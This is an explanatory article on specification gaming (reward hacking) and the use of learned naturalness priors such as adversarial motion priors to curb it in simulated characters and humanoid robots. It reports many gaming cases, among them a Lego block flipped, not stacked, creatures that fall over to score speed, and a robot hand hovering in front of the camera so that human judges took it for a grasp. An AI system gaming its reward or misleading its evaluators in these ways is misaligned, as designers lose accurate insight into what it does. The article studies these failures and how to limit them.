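# Learned naturalness priors as a check on specification gaming

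## What specification gaming is, and why designers reward natural behaviour

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on an objective as written, but in a way the designer did not intend. One possible check is a learned naturalness prior, a model of ordinary behaviour fitted to recordings of people, animals or trusted systems. A designer uses the prior to score or restrict what an optimizer does. Much of the work on such priors comes from computer animation, where researchers wanted simulated characters to reach their goals and also move like living things. Roboticists have since adopted the method.

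### Reinforcement learning

Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the learning program, or agent, receives a description of its situation, called the state. For a simulated human body, the state lists where each limb is and how fast it is moving. The agent then takes an action, such as setting a target angle for every joint. The simulator works out the physics and returns a new state and a reward, a number that rates what just happened. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy, and it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. The goal is to increase the total reward over a whole attempt. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), a system for teaching characters from recorded motion, used a humanoid with a state of 197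 numbers and an action of 36 numbers, and the policy chose a new action thirty times a second.

The designer's intentions enter this loop only through what the designer writes down. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the formula the designer supplies) and the revealed specification (what the system ends up doing). Their example is a robot that should move a mug without breaking anything. The formula might reward keeping a distance from other objects and penalize slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place, which only approximates what the designer wants.

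A stacking task shows that an agent can exploit even a small gap between the reward and the intended task. The designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who had collected around 60 such cases, point out in *Specification gaming* that the learning algorithm did nothing wrong, since it found an easy way to get the reward. They add that a better algorithm can make matters worse, because it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would have missed.

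### Early cases with simulated bodies

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. Artificial evolution is a different method from reinforcement learning, but it also depends on a score. A program rates each creature, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts with Sims among its co-authors, describes his first attempts to evolve locomotion on land. The score was average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like wriggling, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began, so that it could not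 gain speed by falling.

Closing one loophole sometimes opens another. Peter Krcah, building on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some became towers that never moved. He then scored the height of whichever block had started out lowest, and by that measure the creatures jumped almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air.

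By 2017 the bodies and the algorithms were much more capable. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained a humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom to cross courses of hurdles, gaps and walls. They rewarded it mainly for forward speed, usually up to 4 metres per second, with a small bonus for every step without a fall and small penalties for straying from the track and for using torque at the joints. They reported that such bodies tend to exploit gaps in the task specification or get stuck in behaviours that no small change improves, and they called the results "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". In *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues cite this work for its superfluous upper-body movement, peculiar gaits and unrealistic posture. The humanoid did cross the terrain, however. Results also varied considerably between training runs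 with identical settings, and for every type of terrain some runs produced gaits that the researchers found visually pleasing.

### Why "natural" is hard to write down

A reward for forward speed measures only speed and leaves the motion of dozens of joints unspecified. Many ways of moving satisfy it, but only a few look like running. Anyone can recognise those few, but it is hard to write a formula that identifies them. *AMP* (Peng, Ma et al., 2021) describes measuring naturalness as a fundamental challenge for animation by optimization.

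Specification gaming also occurs in tasks that don't involve bodies. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, scored by a standard criterion from geophysics. The program produced layouts that scored very highly, but an expert said nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them. The layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rock, which the criterion didn't exclude because no geologist would have thought to propose one. Much of what people mean by "natural" consists of exclusions like this, which people don't think to state until a program's output violates them.

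### Penalties and motion tracking

The oldest remedy is to write into the reward a few properties that natural movement tends to have. Designers penalize the agent for effort, for asymmetry between left and right, or for sudden changes in force that make a motion jerky. The reward that Heess and colleagues used already included an effort penalty, 0.02 times the squared size of the control signal, but the odd gaits still appeared. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) offer an explanation in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*: designers usually set the effort penalty low for fear of spoiling the main task, so it hardly limits the use of force.

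They also showed that penalties can do better than this. They raised the effort penalty and, to keep learning possible, had the simulator hold the character upright and push it forward, then gradually withdrew this help. A separate term in the training objective discouraged paired limbs from following different control rules. The resulting gaits were symmetric, low-effort and much closer to a real person's, on two-legged, four-legged and six-legged bodies, without any recorded motion. Without the gradual help, the policies failed to move forward or to keep their balance. However, each hand-made penalty encodes a fact that holds only for some movements. A symmetry penalty that suits a steady run is wrong for a baseball pitch, and as the *AMP* paper notes, designers may have to rebalance the terms for every new task.

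Motion tracking replaces the general properties with one recording. In *DeepMimic* the policy receives a clip, typically between half a second and five seconds long, and earns reward at every step for matching the recorded pose at that instant. Joint angles carry 65% of this imitation reward, the positions of hands and feet 15%, and joint speeds and the centre of mass 10% each. Every term shrinks exponentially as the squared error grows. When there is also a task, the total is

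$$r = 0.7\, r_{\text{imitation}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{task}}.$$

The characters learned cartwheels, backflips and spin kicks, and when nothing disturbed them their motion was almost indistinguishable from the recordings.

Peng and colleagues then removed each half of the reward in turn and ran 100 trials of every version. When the character had to hit a target with a spin kick, it succeeded in 99% of trials with both rewards, 55% with the task reward alone and 19% with the imitation reward alone. The recording helped with the task itself, presumably because random exploration would rarely find such a kick. When the character had to throw a ball at a target, it succeeded in 75% of trials with both rewards, 93% with the task reward alone and 5% with the imitation reward alone. However, the policy trained on the task reward alone ran at the target with the ball in its hand instead of throwing it.

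Tracking has limits. The *DeepMimic* policy must keep time with the clip, so it cannot easily slow down to recover from a stumble. A person has to choose the error measure. Training often took several days per skill, and mixing very different clips, such as a frontflip and a sideflip, could leave the policy imitating only some of them. With a large library, a planner must also choose which clip the character should follow at each moment, and this planner limits how well the character can do its task.

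Some of these complaints are now out of date, because tracking can handle a large library of motions. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a single tracking policy on 700 hours of human motion. In simulation, the policy followed 99.6% of test clips from categories of movement absent from its training data, and on a physical humanoid robot it completed 123 of 124 sequences. But it still needs a target motion to follow, and for navigation *SONIC* uses a separate planner to generate one.

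### The learned prior

*AMP* (short for adversarial motion priors) introduced an approach in which data define how a character moves and a simple reward defines what it does. To train a character to cross an obstacle course, for example, the designer sets a task reward for forward progress alone and supplies unlabelled clips of running, jumping and rolling. A second network learns to tell the clips from the character's own movements, and the character earns more style reward the harder its motion is to tell from the clips. Nobody has to choose which clip the character should follow at each moment, and it need not reproduce any clip exactly, which matters because a handful of recordings will never cover every situation. The style reward should discourage gaming, because most of the bizarre ways to earn the task reward look nothing like the recordings and would forfeit it.

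### Measuring resemblance

The second network is a discriminator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the arrangement for generating images and other data, and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The discriminator looks at one sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. If it sees equal numbers of real and generated samples, the best possible discriminator outputs

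$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{policy}}(x)},$$

where the two terms are how often the data and the policy produce $x$. A score of one half means that both produce it equally often. A score near zero means that the policy does it far more than the data do.

A divergence compares two whole distributions instead of rating one sample. The distribution that matters here is the policy's occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Two divergences recur in this field:

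$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x p_{\text{policy}}(x)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{policy}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\big(p_{\text{policy}}(x)-p_{\text{data}}(x)\big)^2}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}.$$

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) and χ² (chi-squared) divergence are both zero when the policy's distribution of behaviour matches the data's. KL divergence takes the ratio of each behaviour's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data, then averages the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's behaviour. The χ² divergence, which *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses to analyse reward hacking, squares the difference between the two frequencies and divides by the frequency in the data, so it heavily penalises behaviour that is rare in the data.

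In a hypothetical set of recordings, every moment is either a step or a slide, and slides are rare. A policy has learned to slide because sliding earns task reward.

| Slides in the recordings | Slides by the policy | Best discriminator's score for a slide | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 1.6 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 2.8 | 249 |

The policy behaves the same way in the last two rows, and only the recordings change. Slides are ten times rarer in the last row's recordings, which nearly doubles KL and increases χ² tenfold. Dropping a behaviour adds little divergence by comparison. A policy that never slides, measured against recordings with 1% slides, has a divergence of about 0.01 on either measure. Neither formula includes a term for what a slide does to the character or its surroundings.

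### Odd behaviour and harmful behaviour

Behaviour can look odd and still serve the designer's purpose. The humanoid of Heess and colleagues moved strangely but crossed its obstacle courses, as intended. The same gait would be useless in a film, where the purpose is how the motion looks. On a physical robot it might be wasteful or dangerous; Peng and colleagues remark in *AMP* that natural motions are also safe and energy-efficient. Sims's falling towers were both odd and useless to someone who wanted locomotion. The ball carrier in *DeepMimic* is a harder case. It was gaming if the designer wanted a throw, but if the designer wanted the ball to reach the target, it was the best policy of the three, and insisting on a natural pitch lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points.

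Some odd behaviour is better than anything the designer had in mind. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, astonished human experts and proved pivotal. A prior fitted to human games would presumably have discouraged the move if given enough weight. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped Lego block on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say that nobody has an objective way to tell the good solutions from the bad ones.

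Specification gaming can also look natural, which is more worrying for a naturalness prior. In one experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand as it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked to the judges like a grasp. Rudner and Toner describe a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that rated applicants by their similarity to people the company had hired before. It gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The fault came from the tool's resemblance to its reference data. A naturalness prior discourages unusual behaviour, so it prevents harm only where harmful strategies are rare in the recordings.

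## How a discriminator turns motion recordings into a reward

AMP takes its discriminator from imitation learning, which trains agents from demonstrations without a written reward. Peng and colleagues adapted an existing imitation method to motion recordings and added a task reward. Their choices determine which unnatural movements reduce the character's reward, and by how much.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

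The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to output whatever action the demonstrator took in each recorded state. It needs a lot of data, because a small mistake puts the agent in a state that the recordings don't cover, where it makes a bigger mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is the best possible, then trains a policy on that reward. This avoids compounding mistakes, but many of its algorithms must solve a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward.

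*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proves that inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning gives the same result as directly choosing a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. In the simplest case, the two occupancy measures match exactly. Exact matching is impractical in a large environment because a finite set of recordings leaves out most states and actions, and the policy would have to avoid all of them merely because nobody had recorded them. Ho and Ermon therefore used a looser measure of difference, which they estimated with a discriminator.

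Their algorithm runs the policy, adjusts the discriminator to tell the policy's states and actions from the demonstrator's, improves the policy by reinforcement learning, and repeats. In the notation of the AMP paper, which swaps Ho and Ermon's labels for the two sources, the reward is

$$r = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big),$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that state $s$ and action $a$ came from the demonstrator. The reward is 0 when $D$ is 0 and about 0.69 when $D$ is one half, and it grows without limit as $D$ approaches 1. With an ideal discriminator, the procedure minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that measures how far each of two distributions is from their average.

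Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control problems, using policies already trained on a known reward as demonstrators. On the hardest problem, a walking humanoid, the imitator matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. The imitator needed about as much simulated practice as the demonstrators had needed with the known reward, so the method spares the designer from writing a reward but does not shorten training.

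### Scoring movement instead of actions

A motion clip records poses, but not the muscle forces that produced them or the joint targets that a simulated character would need to reproduce the motion. Peng and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator pairs of consecutive states, $D(s, s')$, instead of a state and an action. A perfect imitation may not exist, because the actor and the character have different bodies and some recorded transitions may be physically impossible for the character. Peng and colleagues found that the discriminator was still a useful guide.

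The discriminator does not receive the whole state either. A fixed function, the feature map $\Phi$, first extracts the quantities that describe the motion:

- the linear and angular velocity of the pelvis
- the rotation of every joint
- the velocity of every joint
- the positions of the hands and feet

All of these are relative to the character's own body, so where the character is and which way it faces don't matter. The list also leaves out everything about the task, such as the location of a target, so the same recordings can serve many tasks.

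The prior can discourage only abnormalities that the feature map captures. AMP's features describe the geometry and speed of a movement but not the forces behind it. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, point out that two gaits can look alike and still require different amounts of work from a robot's motors. Part of the reason is that human tendons store energy and the robot has no equivalent.

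*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual features with momentum, contact forces and the motion of the centre of mass. Its reference data came from trajectory optimization, which computes physically consistent movements. Its humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than AMP's did at the same success rate, and recovered in about half the time. Even a seemingly redundant feature can matter. Peng and colleagues found that some motions, such as rolling, needed explicit velocities, although two consecutive poses already imply how fast each joint is moving.

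### The loss and the style reward

The discriminator in Ho and Ermon's method limits its output to between 0 and 1, and near either end of that range a large change in the input hardly changes the output. According to *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025), this causes trouble early in training, when the character moves so badly that the discriminator can tell all its movements apart from the recordings. The policy then gets almost no information about which movements were slightly better.

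Peng and colleagues switched to a least-squares loss, which Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, had introduced to make image generators train more steadily. The discriminator now outputs an ordinary number, and training pushes that number towards +1 for recorded transitions and towards −1 for the policy's own:

$$\min_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(D-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[(D+1)^2\big] + \frac{w_{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\lVert\nabla D\rVert^2\big].$$

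Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over samples. The third term, the gradient penalty, measures how steeply the score changes when the features of a recorded transition change slightly, and pushes that slope towards zero. Without it, the score may keep rising beyond the recorded motions, so a policy that follows the score upwards overshoots them. Further training then corrects the discriminator, the policy moves back, and the cycle repeats. Peng and colleagues set the coefficient $w_{\text{gp}}$ to 10. When they removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the gradient penalty was the most important. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final motions had visible flaws.

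A simple formula converts the score into the style reward:

$$r_S = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big].$$

A score of +1 gives a style reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 gives 0. The maximum replaces any negative result with zero, so the style reward always lies between 0 and 1. The policy's total reward at each step is

$$r = w_G\, r_G + w_S\, r_S,$$

where $r_G$ is the task reward. Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 in all their tasks. Most of their task rewards also lie between 0 and 1. For moving at a target speed $v^*$, for instance, the reward is $\exp(-0.25\,(v^*-v)^2)$, where $v$ is the character's speed in the target direction. It equals 1 at the right speed and falls towards 0 as the error grows.

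### The training loop

Training begins with an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator. Each round then has four stages:

1. The policy moves the character for 4,096 steps in total, at thirty steps per simulated second. At every step the simulator supplies the task reward, the current discriminator scores the transition, and the program records the weighted sum.
2. The program adds these transitions to a replay buffer, a store of the policy's output from this round and earlier ones.
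3. The discriminator trains on batches of 256 transitions from the recordings and 256 from the buffer.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses the recorded rewards to improve the policy.

The buffer has a size of 100,000, or about 24 rounds of new data. It stops the discriminator from overfitting to the policy's behavior in the latest round.

Each attempt starts with the character's pose and motion drawn at random from the clips. The character can therefore start in mid-air and practise landing before it has learned to jump, which it couldn't do if it always started from standing. In most tasks, the attempt ends as soon as any part of the body other than a foot touches the ground. Both techniques come from *DeepMimic*.

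Training a policy took 100 to 300 million steps, or 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. At 30 steps per simulated second, those steps amount to about 39 to 116 days of movement.

### What an ideal discriminator pays

Suppose the discriminator were ideal, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit them, and leave out the gradient penalty. For one particular transition $x$, its score has to minimize

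$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\,(D-1)^2 + p_{\text{policy}}(x)\,(D+1)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best score, which agrees with the general formula that Mao and colleagues derived:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x) - p_{\text{policy}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{policy}}(x)}.$$

Substituting this into the style reward gives

$$r_S(x) = 1 - \left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{policy}}(x)}\right)^2.$$

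A transition that occurs equally often in the policy's motion and in the recordings therefore gets a reward of 0.75. A transition that never occurs in the recordings gets 0, even if the policy rarely produces it. The reward approaches 1 only for transitions that are much rarer in the policy's motion than in the recordings.

The earlier example of steps and slides shows how this works for a whole policy. Slides again make up 1% of the recordings.

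| Slides by the policy | Style reward for a slide | Style reward for a step | Average style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2% | 0.56 | 0.753 | 0.749 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

When the policy slides more often than in the recordings, the reward for sliding falls and the reward for stepping rises, which pushes the policy back towards the recorded proportions. The average reward is highest, at 0.75, when the proportions match. This holds for any set of recordings, because the average shortfall, $\sum_x p_{\text{policy}}(x)\,(1 - r_S(x))$, is smallest when the policy's distribution equals that of the recordings.

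As with KL and χ², a policy loses little by dropping a rare behaviour. One that never slides loses less than 0.003. This fits with mode collapse, in which a policy produces only a few of the behaviours in its reference data. Peng and colleagues list mode collapse among AMP's limitations.

The AMP paper states that its least-squares objective minimizes the χ² divergence between the recordings and the policy's behaviour, citing Mao and colleagues, but their proof covers a slightly different case. With labels of +1 and −1, the proof requires the generator's target score to be 0, whereas AMP's style reward is highest at a score of +1. The proof also uses the χ² divergence between the sum of the data and generator distributions and twice the generator distribution, and this divergence can never exceed 2.

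Making slides ten times rarer in the recordings raised the half-sliding policy's ordinary χ² divergence tenfold, but would lower its average style reward only from 0.46 to 0.45. AMP's reward still favours matching the recordings, but it lacks the steep penalty for rare behaviour that makes χ² attractive in theory. Any guarantee stated in terms of χ² would therefore need a separate argument before it applied to AMP.

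### A bounded price on unnatural motion

Suppose a character has to travel at a set speed, and training has produced two ways of doing it. Walking earns a task reward of 0.6 and a style reward of 0.9. Vibrating its legs rapidly and skidding along the floor earns the maximum task reward of 1.0 but a style reward of 0, because nobody in the recordings moves like that.

| | Task reward | Style reward | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
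|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Vibrating | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With equal weights walking wins comfortably. With a task weight of 0.8 and a style weight of 0.2, vibrating wins, although the recordings, the discriminator and both movements are the same as before. The changeover comes at a task weight of about 0.69. (A style reward of 0.9 is more than an ideal discriminator would give for walking in the long run. It is plausible for a policy that has so far walked about half as often as the actors. With 0.75 instead, the same movement wins in each case.)

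The prior penalizes unnatural motion but does not forbid it. The style reward stays between 0 and 1, so a character can lose at most $w_S$ per step by moving unnaturally. A policy trained to maximize the total reward will move unnaturally whenever the extra task reward outweighs the lost style reward.

Suppose the task and style rewards have equal weights, the task reward cannot exceed 1, and a natural movement earns 0.75 for style. A wholly unnatural movement, which earns nothing for style, can then earn a higher total only if the natural one earns less than 0.25 on the task. The prior is therefore a strong deterrent here unless natural movement does the task badly. If the task reward has no upper limit, as when it equals forward speed, no fixed style weight is certain to deter unnatural movement.

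The character receives a style reward at every step, so it loses little by moving oddly for a short time. In one AMP task, the character walks up to a target and strikes it. The task reward is at most 0.3 per step while the character is far away, and 1 at every step after the hit. With the task and style rewards each weighted 0.5, ten steps of grotesque lunging, a third of a second, lose at most 5 points. Each step by which the lunge shortens the approach gains at least 0.35. Ignoring the usual discount on later rewards, the lunge increases the total reward if it brings the hit forward by half a second.

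Ending an attempt when the character falls is much harsher, because the character loses all later reward of both kinds. But a designer has to specify each such condition by hand, as with the older penalties.

A larger style weight discourages vibrating, but it also discourages every other departure from the recordings, including those the task requires. In practice the style weight can be small. *Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to cross stairs, gaps and platforms with AMP's loss and clipped reward unchanged. It gave style a weight of 0.25 and gave a weight of 2.0 to each of two task rewards, for following the commanded speed and the commanded rate of turn. By its formula, losing the entire style reward lowers the total reward about as much as a speed error of 0.18 metres per second. It also kept 20 hand-written terms for regularization and safety,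 which covered problems such as sliding feet, excessive torque and steps on the edge of a stair.

A small penalty for unnatural motion can still have a large effect. When Zhu and colleagues removed the prior, success at climbing stairs in simulation fell from 100% to zero. They attribute this to the high leg lifts that such terrain requires. The recordings presumably helped the policy find those movements, as the recorded kick did in *DeepMimic*, and that help depends little on the size of the penalty.

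### Why the discriminator keeps training

The formula for the ideal score contains $p_{\text{policy}}$, which changes every time the policy does. A discriminator trained only against the first, flailing policy could separate its movements from the recordings by a simple difference, for example that the character's joints move much too fast. A policy that slowed its joints down would then earn a good score while still moving nothing like a person. Continued training prevents this because the slow, odd movements enter the replay buffer and the discriminator trains on them with a target of −1. Their score falls, and the policy has to correct the remaining differences to raise it.

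The same process also corrects errors in the discriminator. A neural network can give a high score to a movement that resembles nothing in its training data, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such errors. Once the policy exploits one, the movement becomes common in the buffer and the discriminator learns to score it lower. This correction comes only after the exploit, and it depends on the features capturing what is wrong with the movement. A discriminator that stays fixed while the policy trains is not corrected this way.

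One drawback of continual training is that the reward for a given movement changes while the policy is learning from it. The same walk might receive a reward of 0.9 early on and 0.75 later. *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid system that trains its policy from motion data by a different method, cites the sensitivity of adversarial training to reward scaling, discriminator design and other settings. Peng and colleagues also trained a new discriminator from scratch for every policy. They note that each discriminator learns from the output of a policy with a particular task, which may make it harder to reuse elsewhere.

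### Changes since 2021

AMP remains a standard method. Peng (2025) includes it alongside *DeepMimic* in *MimicKit*, a software toolkit for motion imitation, and recommends choosing between them by application. Tracking still reproduces difficult, fast motions more reliably. *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid walking system, keeps AMP's pairs of consecutive states and gradient penalty, but it adjusts the balance between task and style during training instead of fixing it in advance.

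Many later discriminators take more than two states as input. Li and colleagues give a typical range of two to eight frames, Zhu and colleagues use short sequences, and *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten frames. A longer window can reveal faults that no single transition shows, such as a limp, where every instant might pass for part of an ordinary step.

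Some systems have gone back to the logarithmic reward. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses it with a weight of 0.5. This reward has no upper limit, so the difference in reward between natural and unnatural motion can exceed the weight. A transition with $D = 0.99$ earns 4.6 before weighting. The lowest possible reward is still zero, so this version doesn't rule out any motion either.

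The largest change is to what counts as natural at a given moment. The original discriminator compares every movement with the whole collection of recordings, so a movement scores well if it would be normal in any of them. A character that should be running can therefore earn style reward by walking. When Zhu and colleagues trained walking and running together, their robot learned to walk fast with long strides, so they had to train the two gaits separately.

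One solution is to use several discriminators. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026), which teaches a robot to avoid thrown balls, divides 90 clips of evasive movement among four discriminators, one each for dodging left, right, forwards and backwards. The reward comes from the discriminator for the direction in which the robot needs to dodge.

Lu and colleagues use two discriminators. When the robot's body tilts more than about 37 degrees from vertical, the style reward comes from one trained on a clip of someone falling and getting up. Otherwise it comes from one for walking and running, which also receives the commanded speed as an input. Its reference data come mostly from a walking clip at low commanded speeds and mostly from a running clip at high speeds. With these three clips, a single policy learned to get up, walk and run on a physical robot, though they did not compare it with a policy trained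 on a single discriminator. Because the policy controls the robot's posture, it could in principle exploit the tilt rule by falling over to change which clips apply. The task reward discourages this by penalizing falls.

Other designs keep one discriminator and give it information about the situation. *T-GMP* (2026) gives it the shape of the terrain, so that styles for different ground do not merge into one. Mo and colleagues add a small network that adjusts the discriminator's score according to the task, trained to give more weight to the recordings that suit the current situation. In a ball-dribbling task, the average total task reward rose from 319 with ordinary AMP to 456. Most of that gain came from giving the network information about the task, since a version that weighted all recordings equally reached 441. In a dodging task, the equal-weight version scored 430, barely better than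 AMP's 424, and the full method reached 458.

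## Experiments with simulated characters

Peng and colleagues tested AMP on three simulated bodies. The humanoid had 34 degrees of freedom (independent directions in which its joints could move), the dog had 64 and the Tyrannosaurus had 59. The humanoid did most of the work, on five kinds of task:

- moving in a given direction at a given speed
- reaching a location
- dribbling a ball to a location
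- walking up to a target and striking it
- crossing obstacle courses or narrow stepping stones

Peng and colleagues kept the task and style weights equal throughout. They scored the policies by normalized return, which ranges from 0 (the lowest possible total task reward) to 1 (the highest). Each score averages three training runs, with 32 attempts per run.

### Training with and without recordings

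The AMP paper compares its method with two alternatives. One is a policy trained from scratch on the task reward alone. The other is a latent-space model, in which a controller first learns to copy the recordings and a second network then learns to steer it towards the task. All three reached comparable task performance, but the policies trained without recordings moved much less naturally than the other two. The task reward alone therefore did little to encourage natural movement.

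The latent-space models learned the tasks fastest, although their controllers had already used 300 million steps of pre-training. They sometimes moved unnaturally because the second network could send the controller commands unlike any from its pre-training. AMP reduced this problem by scoring the motion itself.

In this comparison, the researchers judged naturalness themselves from videos. They measured motion quality numerically only in a separate test, where the character imitated one clip and had no other task. They aligned the character's motion with the clip in time and measured the average distance between corresponding joints. Motion tracking had a lower error than AMP on 18 of 20 movements. For a walk, the error was 1.8 centimetres with motion tracking and 3.0 with AMP. For a backflip, it was 7.6 centimetres with motion tracking and 15 with AMP.

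In *Learning Martial Arts Motion Skills for Animating Opponents in VR Sparring Games*, Wen, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers still mostly evaluate characters by tracking error, task success and robustness, supplemented by demonstrations. They collected 17.8 minutes of motion from five black belts, trimmed it, and used it to train characters with adversarial style rewards. Martial arts practitioners then judged the results for plausibility, smoothness and form.

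### How the recordings limit the task

The AMP study's most informative experiment changed only the recordings. The humanoid had to move in a given direction at a target speed between 1 and 5 metres per second.

| Recordings | Length | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 434 seconds | 0.90 |
| Walking only | 230 seconds | 0.46 |
| Running only | 204 seconds | 0.63 |

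With the varied clips, the character walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5. It also leaned into turns and slowed down before sharp changes of direction. With walking clips alone, it never ran, so it did not reach the higher speeds. With running clips alone, it could not move slowly enough.

The task reward for this experiment is $\exp(-0.25\,(v^*-v)^2)$. If target speeds are spread evenly over the range, a character that always walks in the right direction at 1 metre per second averages about 0.44, and one that always runs at 4 metres per second averages about 0.66. The two restricted policies therefore did about as well as characters with a single fixed speed.

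The reward weights alone do not explain why the walking policy kept walking. Suppose the target speed is 5 metres per second and the character walks at 2. It receives about 0.1 for the task and perhaps 0.75 for style, which gives a weighted total of about 0.43. An unnatural sprint at the target speed would receive 1 for the task and 0 for style, for a weighted total of 0.5, so it would score higher if the character could stay upright. A plausible explanation is that training improves a policy by small changes, and the first changes away from walking lose style reward before they gain much speed. If so, the prior worked partly because the optimizer failed to find a higher-scoring unnatural gait, and a stronger optimizer might find one.

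A restrictive style does not always lower the score. How much a prior lowers it depends on how well the recorded behaviour suits the task. A humanoid trained on 18 seconds of zombie walking scored 0.94 on the same task, because the researchers fixed its target speed at 1 metre per second. On a ball-dribbling task, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.78 with the varied locomotion clips.

### New behaviour from old recordings

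The character can also combine behaviours that no single clip shows together. For the striking task, Peng and colleagues supplied 15 clips of people either walking or punching, never both. The policy learned to walk up to the target and then punch it, with a return of 0.73. AMP's discriminator receives only two consecutive states at a time, so it places almost no constraint on the order of behaviours over several seconds. Only the brief transition from walking to punching lacks a close match in the clips.

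In another experiment they added clips of people getting up from the ground. The character learned to tuck into a roll when it fell forward, which put it in position to get up sooner. None of the clips showed this recovery. This kind of novelty is useful because the roll served the task and still looked like something a person might do.

Combining movements simultaneously was harder. Peng and colleagues gave the humanoid the task of walking in a given direction while holding its right hand at a given height.

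| Recordings | Return for walking | Return for hand height |
|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Waving only | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Both, in separate clips | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With both sets of clips, the policy did well on both parts of the task, though some of its movements looked unnatural, especially when the hand had to be high. With waving clips alone, it shuffled clumsily in the required direction. This sacrificed some style reward for task reward, which the weighted sum allows.

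The freedom to recombine movements also limits what the prior can prevent. The style reward for a punch is the same whatever the fist hits, because the discriminator's features describe only the character's body. The simulations contained little besides that body, the terrain and, in some tasks, a ball or a target, so a policy could hardly damage anything. Nobody measured whether natural-looking policies did less damage than odd ones.

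### Copying a motion more closely

AMP rewards a general resemblance to the recordings, but an animator sometimes needs one particular motion reproduced frame by frame. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, changed the discriminator's input for this purpose. At each moment, their method (ADD) subtracts the character's features from those of the reference pose:

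$$\Delta = \Phi(s_{\text{reference}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{character}}).$$

The discriminator's only positive example is $\Delta = 0$, a perfect match, and its negative examples are the errors the policy makes. As the policy corrects the easy errors, the discriminator puts more weight on the difficult ones. These changing weights replace the hand-chosen weights in *DeepMimic*'s reward.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods by average position error, in metres. Unlike the measure in the AMP study, theirs compares the two bodies at the same instant and includes the character's position in the world.

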